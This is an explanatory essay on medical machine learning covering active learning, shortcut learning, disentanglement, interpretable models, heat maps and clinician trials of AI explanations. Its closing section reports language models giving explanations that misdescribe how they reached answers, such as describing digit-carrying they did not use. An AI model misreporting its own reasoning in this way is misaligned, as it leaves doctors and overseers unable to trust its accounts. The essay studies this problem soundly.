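With enough past patients whose outcomes are known, an algorithm could learn that weight itself. The doctor's advice is most valuable when there are too few such patients.

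**Labelling the cases the model asks about.** This is active learning. *Active Learning for Forecasting Severity among Patients with Post Acute Sequelae* (2025), a study of long COVID, sets out a simple version. Applied to the hospital's pneumonia model, it would work as follows:

1. Radiologists label a small number of X-rays, and the engineers train a first model on them.
2. The model calculates the probabilities of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for every unlabelled X-ray.
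3. The program subtracts one probability from the other and ignores the sign. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 scores 0.94, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.10.
4. A radiologist labels the X-ray with the lowest score, where the model is least sure.
5. The engineers add it to the training set, retrain the model and return to step 2.

Selecting images for labeling by the model's uncertainty misses those it gets wrong with confidence. *Learning to Select Like Humans* (2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, also selecting images where the model focuses on a different area from the one radiologists have marked. This requires radiologists to outline regions as well as supply labels.

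Choosing which images to label, known as active learning, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the reduction depends on what it is compared with. In *When uncertainty guides learning* (2026), a model classified kidney CT images with 99.71% accuracy after training on 2,000 labelled images out of 8,716. Choosing images with uncertain predictions helped in the early rounds, but by the end the advantage over random selection was not statistically significant. For three-dimensional scans, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) notes that the only two rigorous comparisons with well-designed random selection had found too little evidence to recommend active learning, then presents a method that beats such random selection. In *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026), Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi use a short pilot phase to predict which strategy will reach a required performance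 with the fewest labels. They report needing up to 82% fewer labels than with a poorly chosen strategy.

Active learning needs a doctor to label examples, so it counts as involving the doctor in training the model, but it is meant to reduce the time the doctor spends.

### Real data are simpler than they look

The cube calculation assumes that patients are spread evenly through the space, and they are not. A chest X-ray may have a million pixels, but almost every combination of brightness values looks like static. Actual X-rays have ribs, a heart and two lungs in roughly the same places, and differ in far fewer ways. In mathematical terms, the data lie near a lower-dimensional structure.

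Beyer and colleagues noted this exception themselves. They generated points that had up to 100 variables but depended on only two underlying numbers, and the contrast between near and far neighbours remained about as strong as in one or two dimensions. They also noted that neighbours stay meaningful when data form tight clusters and the new point falls inside one of them. The contrast between near and far patients therefore depends on the number of ways in which patients really differ, which may be far smaller than the number of measurements.

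Deep networks exploit this structure, and they can learn much of it without labels. In pretraining, a network learns from a very large collection of images to summarise each one as a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. Developers call the result a foundation model because they can adapt it to many tasks. The network has already learned what tissue looks like, so a hospital with a few labelled cases only has to teach it which kinds of tissue go with which diagnosis. Berisha and colleagues recommended pretraining in 2021, alongside features chosen by experts.

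Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, tried this on a rare group of cancers. Their best model, Atlas2, had been trained on 5.5 million microscope slides and got no further training for this task. It turns each small patch of tissue into 2,048 numbers. For each of 137 tumours of 12 types, a pathologist marked a region and the program searched the other cases for the most similar tissue. Averaged over the types, the closest match had the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time, and at least one of the five closest did 81.3% of the time. Three types had only two cases each, and the program matched each case to the other in two of those types but not in the third. All the slides came from one institution, so the results may be worse elsewhere. Even so, searching by distance among 2,048 variables would not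 work if tissue were spread evenly through the space.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping*, trained models on a few labelled slides per cancer subtype. With ten slides for each of 30 types of brain tumour, their best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.679, where guessing would give about 0.03. Without any labelled slides, the same foundation model reached about 0.41. Childhood cancers were much harder. Each task had only three to five subtypes to tell apart, yet the best average result was 0.442 with one slide per subtype, 0.543 with five and 0.551 with ten. Some subtypes had no more than five different slides to train on, so going from five to ten added little new information.

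Pretraining weakens Holzinger's argument from scarce data but doesn't refute it. Models can now learn from ten labels what once took thousands, but a score of 0.55 is too low for a diagnosis, and the shortfall is greatest where there are the fewest cases. Like AlphaFold, these systems still rely on human knowledge. Every label came from a diagnosis, and the foundation models that He and colleagues used had learned from images paired with written text, in one case with added knowledge about diseases.

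### Help with training, not a reason to review every decision

The curse of dimensionality is a good reason to involve doctors in training a model when there are few patients, many measurements, and no large collection of similar data for pretraining. A small study of a new blood test for a rare disease would be an example. The reason is much weaker for chest X-rays or common tumours, where doctors contribute mainly by supplying labels.

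High-dimensional medical data is not a direct reason for a doctor to review each decision. A neurologist looking at one patient's result cannot tell that the model's AUC of 0.998 came from choosing variables on the wrong data. Testing the model on new patients would reveal this.

An indirect argument for involving doctors starts from what Berisha and colleagues call blind spots, which are combinations of measurements that no patient in the training data has. Two models can agree on every available case and still give opposite answers for a patient in a blind spot, and the developers have no way of knowing which is right. This argument justifies passing only unusual patients to a doctor, and only if doctors do better than the model on them, which we cannot learn from the mathematics. Berisha and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring, in which developers keep checking whether the patients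 a model now receives still resemble the ones it learned from.

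## Can a model separate causes of disease from accidental signals without a doctor?

The last item on Holzinger's list of what a machine must do is to disentangle the explanatory factors behind the data. Holzinger and colleagues took it from Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how algorithms can turn raw data into more useful descriptions. A machine cannot do this from unlabelled data alone and needs some outside knowledge. Doctors often supply that knowledge, though it can also come from other sources.

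Every pixel of a chest X-ray depends on several causes. Pneumonia can make part of a lung look paler, but the patient's age and build, the scanner, and the way hospital staff position people also affect the image. A network that disentangled these causes would turn the million pixel values into a short list of numbers, including one for the disease, one for age and one for the scanner. If the same patient had a second X-ray on a different machine, only the scanner number would change.

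Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from teaching a network to ignore the scanner or the patient's age. It is often hard to know in advance which information will matter. Age may be a distraction in diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray, but it is essential in predicting whether the patient will survive. They therefore recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding little information. They expected networks to learn this separation from huge numbers of unlabelled examples, helped by general assumptions, such as that different factors tend to vary independently.

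### Why data alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled examples alone are not enough to identify the separate factors that produced them. If two or more independent factors produce a set of images, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, with every new factor depending on every old one. The mixed factors can produce the same images equally often, so an algorithm that receives only the images cannot tell which set is the true one.

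The simplest case has two factors, the severity of a disease (*z*₁) and the contrast of the scanner (*z*₂). Let both be independent standard Gaussians, which means that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

The probability density of the original pair is e^(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the sum of the squares. Multiplying out shows that *u*² + *v*² = *z*₁² + *z*₂², and a rotation preserves area. So the pair (*u*, *v*) has the same density, and *u* and *v* are also independent standard Gaussians.

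Suppose two equally sick patients, both with a severity of 1, are X-rayed on scanners with contrasts of 1 and −1. The first has *u* = 1.41 and the second has *u* = 0. An algorithm that used *u* to measure disease would rate the first patient as much sicker, and no number of additional unlabelled X-rays would reveal the mistake. This is easy to see with Gaussians because they look the same from every angle, but Locatello and colleagues show that the result also holds for distributions without that symmetry.

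They accept that disentangling may still work in practice, since real images may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures, such as geometric shapes and cars. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. They also found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors, and no evidence that disentangling reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

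Labels give a model some outside knowledge, but they may not be enough for it to tell a disease from an accidental signal. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), shows up clearly on an X-ray. If every training patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does, a model that detects drains will match the labels as well as one that detects collapsed lungs. Researchers call the drain a **shortcut**, a signal that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

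A doctor could point out that the drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung. A few X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains would also help. If the shortcut is the scanner, a log of which machine took each image would help too. Developers can use all of this information before anyone installs the model. The theorem therefore supports using outside knowledge during training, but it gives no reason for a doctor to review each decision.

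### The asthma rule

The best-known case of doctors explaining a model's mistake comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s. It trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each variable.

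Another program in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

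The prediction was correct as long as hospitals went on treating asthma patients this way. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who should be admitted, and hospitals relying on a model that rated these patients as low risk might have sent them home. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same urgent care. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs could reasonably use the same model that would be dangerous for admissions.

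The team assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this, but they could not find out what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team decided to use only models they could understand, such as logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a person could change that weight by hand.

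Caruana and colleagues later used one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Their model draws a separate risk graph for each of 46 variables, adds ten graphs for pairs of variables, and sums the scores. This readable model was no less accurate than random forests, whose workings are hard to follow. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

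The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before changing anything. An expert can delete a misleading graph or redraw it, for example so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the asthma variable before training would not solve the problem, according to Caruana, presumably because the model would learn the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing.

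"You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," Caruana writes. But the doctors explained it, and from their explanation the team learned that the pattern would become dangerous once the model guided admissions. An expert also has to decide how much asthma should raise the score, since the records contain few asthma patients who went without urgent care. This strongly supports the claim that engineers need doctors' knowledge while building a model. The support for having doctors review every decision is weaker, because the doctors fixed the problem once for all patients, and a doctor looking at a single low score might not have guessed that asthma had caused it.

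### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is harder to notice in an image model, which has no list of variables where an entry like asthma would look suspicious. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1% of those from the other two sources. They trained one model on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new images.

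| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The top figure is misleading because, when the images are pooled, a model can do well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. This doesn't help within a single hospital, and the AUC falls. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

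A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took their COVID-positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The models relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images shifted the models' estimated odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

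Newer networks can fail in the same way as these older ones. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology foundation models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. The review notes that a model may contain information about the hospital without using it to reach a diagnosis. But when researchers deliberately linked centres to diagnoses in that test, the models that picked up more of the technical differences between centres tended to make more errors.

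The evidence on chest drains is mixed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was visible and only 0.770 when it was not. They trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. But the labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one, and another data set included an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

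### How doctors can correct a model

One method is to correct the model's reasons during training. Ordinary training reduces only the prediction error, so it has no preference between a model that relies on the lung and an equally accurate one that relies on the drain. Engineers can add a penalty:

total score = prediction error + λ × (reliance on the unwanted signal)²

Reliance measures how much the output changes when the signal changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two models both have an error of 0.10, but their reliance on the drain is 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 1, their totals are 0.74 and 0.11, so training now favours the second model. In early versions of this method, someone had to mark the irrelevant area on each image. Radiologists are well suited to this work, but it is slow.

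A **concept bottleneck model** lets a doctor correct the steps between image and diagnosis. One part of the model predicts named clinical concepts, such as whether a lump has an irregular edge, and another part calculates the diagnosis from those concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes how a user can correct a wrongly predicted concept and have the model recalculate its answer.

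*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) measured how much correcting a model's wrong concepts could help in cancer imaging. The corrections raised the AUC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. No doctors took part. The researchers took the corrections from the known answers, so the results assume someone who spots every wrong concept and never makes a mistake.

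Correcting only some of the concepts can even make a model's results worse. In *TRACE* (2026), a concept bottleneck for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, correcting the most influential concepts first quickly improved the results. But correcting more than two concepts in random order made the results worse than correcting none. The concepts depend on one another, so a corrected tumour measurement may contradict an uncorrected percentage change. A busy doctor who corrects whichever errors she happens to notice may be working in something closer to random order.

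A clinician who corrects a concept for one patient is reviewing a decision, and the model will make the same mistake with the next patient. If engineers use the corrections to improve the model, the clinician is also helping to train it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a way to do both by adding a layer of concepts to an existing imaging model. Experts can then look for systematic errors and retrain only the final stage.

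Doctors can also audit a finished model. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes a method from the University of Washington and Stanford for auditing classifiers that detect melanoma. An image generator alters a photograph of a skin lesion until the classifier changes its answer, and dermatologists describe what changed in the image. According to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), an audit found that five dermatology classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A dermatologist is needed to judge which of these differences matter.

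However, the altered pictures may mislead the dermatologists. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change may come from the image generator's biases rather than from the features the classifier uses. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* describes a sensible check, which is to audit classifiers trained to detect one known concept and see whether the audit finds that concept.

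### Remedies that need no doctor

Collecting data from many hospitals is an alternative, but it is useful only if the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis. Otherwise the model can use the hospital as a shortcut, as happened with the Mount Sinai and NIH model. Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing patients so that pneumonia was equally common at both sites. The model then performed about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two training sites. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one site, the model's score on pooled images rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

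Engineers can often fix such an imbalance themselves. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays chosen so that 95% of the patients followed a pattern: those with fluid were of one sex and those without it were of the other. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.79 on the standard test images but 0.46, worse than guessing, when they reversed the pattern. Repeating the rare combinations more often during training raised the AUC on the reversed pattern to 0.84, while a method that disentangles sex from disease raised it only to 0.49. Using both gave 0.85, hardly better than repetition alone, but removed more of the information about sex from the part of the model that detects fluid.

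Rebalancing needs a record of each patient's sex, which a clerk can supply, but someone must first suspect that the model is using sex as a shortcut. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends disentangling to several shortcuts at once.

Automated tests can flag possible accidental signals without a doctor. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one signal, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can tell COVID-19 images from the others, the data set contains that shortcut. The tests found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The difference may be due to the medical professionals' curation or to where the images came from. The tests find only signals that somebody has thought to look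 for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* is less ambitious, using software to screen a large collection and suggest which images people should check.

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal shortcuts that nobody guessed in advance, but it can miss those present at both the original and new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning predicted COVID-19 in both of their data sets, so the half of the performance that remained at new hospitals was also partly spurious.

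The most direct challenge to the doctor's role comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, who had a language model name the shortcuts. They used 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. Their method worked as follows:

1. A network that had already learned from X-rays turned each image into a set of numbers, and a second program broke these down into thousands of visual features.
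2. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from those without.
3. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10 according to how likely it was to be a spurious cue. High scores went to chest drains, the leads of heart monitors and lettering at the edge of the image.
4. The researchers trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the features that had the highest scores.

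Each model's score was its accuracy in the worst-performing of four groups, which covered patients with and without a collapsed lung, each with and without a drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several versions trained with the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, although no doctor had identified the drain as an accidental signal.

A figure of 56% is still poor, because tossing a coin would get about half of each group right. Each group in the test had only 25 patients, so small differences between methods mean little. Fel and colleagues also used drain labels from an automatic detector to assemble some of the images and choose the settings. Although no doctor took part, the language model presumably learned from medical writing that a drain is a treatment, so the method still drew on doctors' knowledge.

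Tests for blur, lettering or the hospital of origin would not have caught the asthma rule. Asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, but urgent treatment did save them. Other hospitals that treated asthma just as urgently would have produced the same pattern, so more data might only have made the rule look more reliable. Someone could see the danger only if they knew how hospitals treat these patients and how this hospital planned to use the model. A language model's training data may well cover how hospitals treat them, but somebody would have to tell it about this hospital's plans.

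## Do explanations let a doctor check a model's answer?

The researchers who found the asthma rule could read it because one of their programs output its rules in words. Holzinger wants doctors to be able to retrace individual decisions in a similar way, even when an AI system has overruled them. Holzinger and colleagues expect this to be useful in teaching, research and court as well.

Holzinger and colleagues concede that experts often cannot explain their own decisions. When a doctor and a model disagree, the model may therefore produce a clear list of reasons while the doctor has only a strong feeling that the patient looks ill, even though the doctor may be right.

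An explanation lets doctors check a model's answer only if it describes what the model did and makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Models that a doctor can read

Some models are interpretable by design, meaning their own structure can serve as the explanation. Holzinger and colleagues give linear regression and decision trees as examples. The simplest kind to check is a risk score that adds up points. The one below, with invented numbers, estimates a pneumonia patient's chance of dying.

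| Item | Points | Applies to this patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | yes |
| Aged 80 or over | +1.5 | yes |
| More than 30 breaths a minute | +1.0 | yes |
| Newly confused | +1.0 | yes |
| Low blood pressure | +1.2 | no |
| History of asthma | −0.6 | no |

The total for this patient is −4.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = −0.5. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns this into a probability of 38%.

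Suppose the doctor knows that the patient has had dementia for years and is no more confused than usual. She can remove the point for new confusion, which brings the total to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. She can also see that asthma lowers the score and ask why. She can see the whole calculation, but she can't tell from it whether the weights are right.

This works because each item means something to a doctor. A score that added up a million pixel values would be just as open to inspection, but nobody could make sense of it. So for images, developers mostly use neural networks and try to explain them afterwards.

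### Explaining a black box afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that studies a model from the outside or traces its calculations. A well-known example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It imitates a complicated model with a simple one that has to be accurate only for cases close to the one in question. For a chest X-ray it works like this:

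1. The program divides the X-ray into patches.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs every copy through the model and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple model, usually a sum with one number per patch, to those outputs.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

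*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the original model, and π gives more weight to copies closer to the patient's own image, *x*. *L* measures how unfaithful *g* is to *f* by adding up the squared differences between their outputs, each multiplied by its weight in π. Ω penalises complexity, such as the number of patches that *g* uses, because a longer explanation can be more faithful but is harder to read.

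Suppose only two patches matter, a shadow in the left lung and the letter "L" that marks the patient's left side. The model outputs 0.90 for pneumonia when both are visible, 0.80 when the program hides the shadow, 0.30 when it hides the letter and 0.20 when it hides both. The following sum fits all four results exactly:

*g* = 0.20 + 0.10 × shadow + 0.60 × letter

where "shadow" and "letter" are 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The letter matters six times as much as the shadow, and a radiologist who saw this would rightly distrust the model.

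The fit is not always so good. Suppose the output is 0.90 when both patches are visible and 0.20 in every other case. If all four versions count equally, the best sum is 0.025 + 0.35 × shadow + 0.35 × letter. This sum predicts that hiding the letter would lower the output by 0.35, but the actual drop would be 0.70. A doctor who received only the explanation could not tell how far off it was.

**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes them as the most common form of explanation in medical imaging. The simplest method uses the same calculus as training to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs to each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

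A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found, as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the model may have detected an infection there, or it may have responded to the edge of the heart. The doctor has to guess, and she will probably assume the model detected what she would have looked for. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* likewise warns that ambiguous explanations can reinforce what the reader already believes.

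**Activation maximisation** explains a category and not a patient. It searches for the image *x* that the network would most confidently put in class *c*, such as "pneumonia":

maximise log *p*(*c* | *x*) − λ‖*x*‖²

The first term is the log of the network's probability for that class. The second keeps pixel values small, and λ sets how strongly. The result is usually a mostly grey picture with a few edges and patterns. Replacing the second term with log *p*(*x*), from another model that estimates how realistic an image is, gives more natural pictures. But Holzinger and colleagues caution that if this model fits its data too closely, it can hide the faults engineers are looking for. A chest drain in the picture for "collapsed lung" would be a useful warning to engineers, but it wouldn't help a doctor with a particular patient, because the picture is the same for every patient.

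### Measuring the quality of an explanation

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, argued that somebody has to measure how good a model's explanations are. They proposed the term causability, modelled on usability, for how well an explanation gives a particular person a causal understanding of the result. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, treats explainability as a property of the machine and causability as a property of the human. He wants doctors to be able to ask "what-if" questions, like the one asked by the doctor who removed the point for confusion. A doctor might ask, for example, whether a diagnosis would change if the cells on a slide were slightly bigger.

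In 2020 Holzinger, Carrington and Müller turned the idea into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The topics include whether the data included the relevant causal factors, whether the explanations made sense in the context of the user's work, whether the user could change their level of detail and understand them without help, and whether they arrived in time. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1.

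The scale is quick to use, and it could show a developer that doctors find an explanation confusing. But it records only what users think of an explanation, not whether the explanation accurately describes the model or whether doctors who read it make better decisions. A completely false explanation could score close to 1 if it was clear, prompt and consistent.

*Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis, 2023) reviewed 198 articles on medical AI systems that give explanations and found that very few reported any participation by physicians.

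### Heat maps and a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA* that is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Regulators had recently called for explanations as a safeguard against errors, but nobody had shown that they worked.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was due to assess two patients without AI and six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of those six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half the participants also received heat maps.

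The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that have nothing to do with pneumonia. Another model linked being overweight with heart failure, and its heat maps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). These maps accurately showed what the models were doing, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to ignore the prediction.

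| What clinicians received | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with these heat maps largely solving the problem, since even a 7-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

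Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. That is hard with a chest X-ray, because the ribs lie across the lungs and a highlighted bone can easily look like highlighted lung.

Heat maps don't seem to add much to a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

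### Explanations in words

A language model can write its own explanation. This seems to solve the main problem with heat maps, which can highlight an infection but not name it. Several trials published in 2026 tested how doctors respond to these explanations.

The most encouraging of them, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The control group had no AI. The other three groups each received GPT-4's output in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

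Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes.

Their own figures leave room for doubt about that. The table gives the share of cases in which radiologists followed the model's leading diagnosis.

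| Form of advice | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists resisted wrong advice equally well whether it came with detailed reasoning or hardly any. They did worse when given a list of five possible diagnoses, perhaps because the list looked complete. They followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time even when its step-by-step explanation contained errors.

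The results may also have been better because GPT-4 gave more accurate answers when asked to reason step by step. It was right in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on its list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. However, the wrong answers in those cases came from only four patients, which is very little evidence. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice could make the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

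A persuasive explanation can itself mislead a doctor. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest images with help from OpenAI's models. Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a sarcoma and described the scan in convincing detail, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. Experts' odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were roughly half those of other readers (odds ratio 0.54).

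Citations showed a similar pattern. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

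Most of that harm occurred when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. Among doctors who were right before they saw a wrong answer from CORA, 23 of the 25 who found no citation supporting it kept their own answer, compared with 8 of the 23 who found one. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so those already inclined to switch may have been more likely to see support. Trusting citations was generally reasonable, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most doctors found a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not. Every doctor who saw CORA's answer also saw its sources, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better or worse without them.

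None of these trials showed that how good an explanation felt to clinicians predicted their performance. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the form they received. This is a reason to be wary of using questionnaires like the System Causability Scale instead of measuring decisions.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

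Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. A language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes, may look like a record of its calculations without being one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one of Anthropic's models adding 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

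Medical developers often overlook the difference between a model's chain of thought and its actual reasoning. Of 35 medical papers that Barez and colleagues examined, 14 based their main claims on the assumption that the chain of thought showed how the model really reasoned.

A doctor can't detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it carefully. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused the answer. To test whether it did, someone has to change the input and see what happens to the model's output.

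In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi tested six language models on 150 questions from a medical exam. Each model answered a question and listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Removing the jaw and palate findings didn't change the model's answer, but removing the heart defect did. Overall, only 23.3% of the listed concepts changed the answer when removed.

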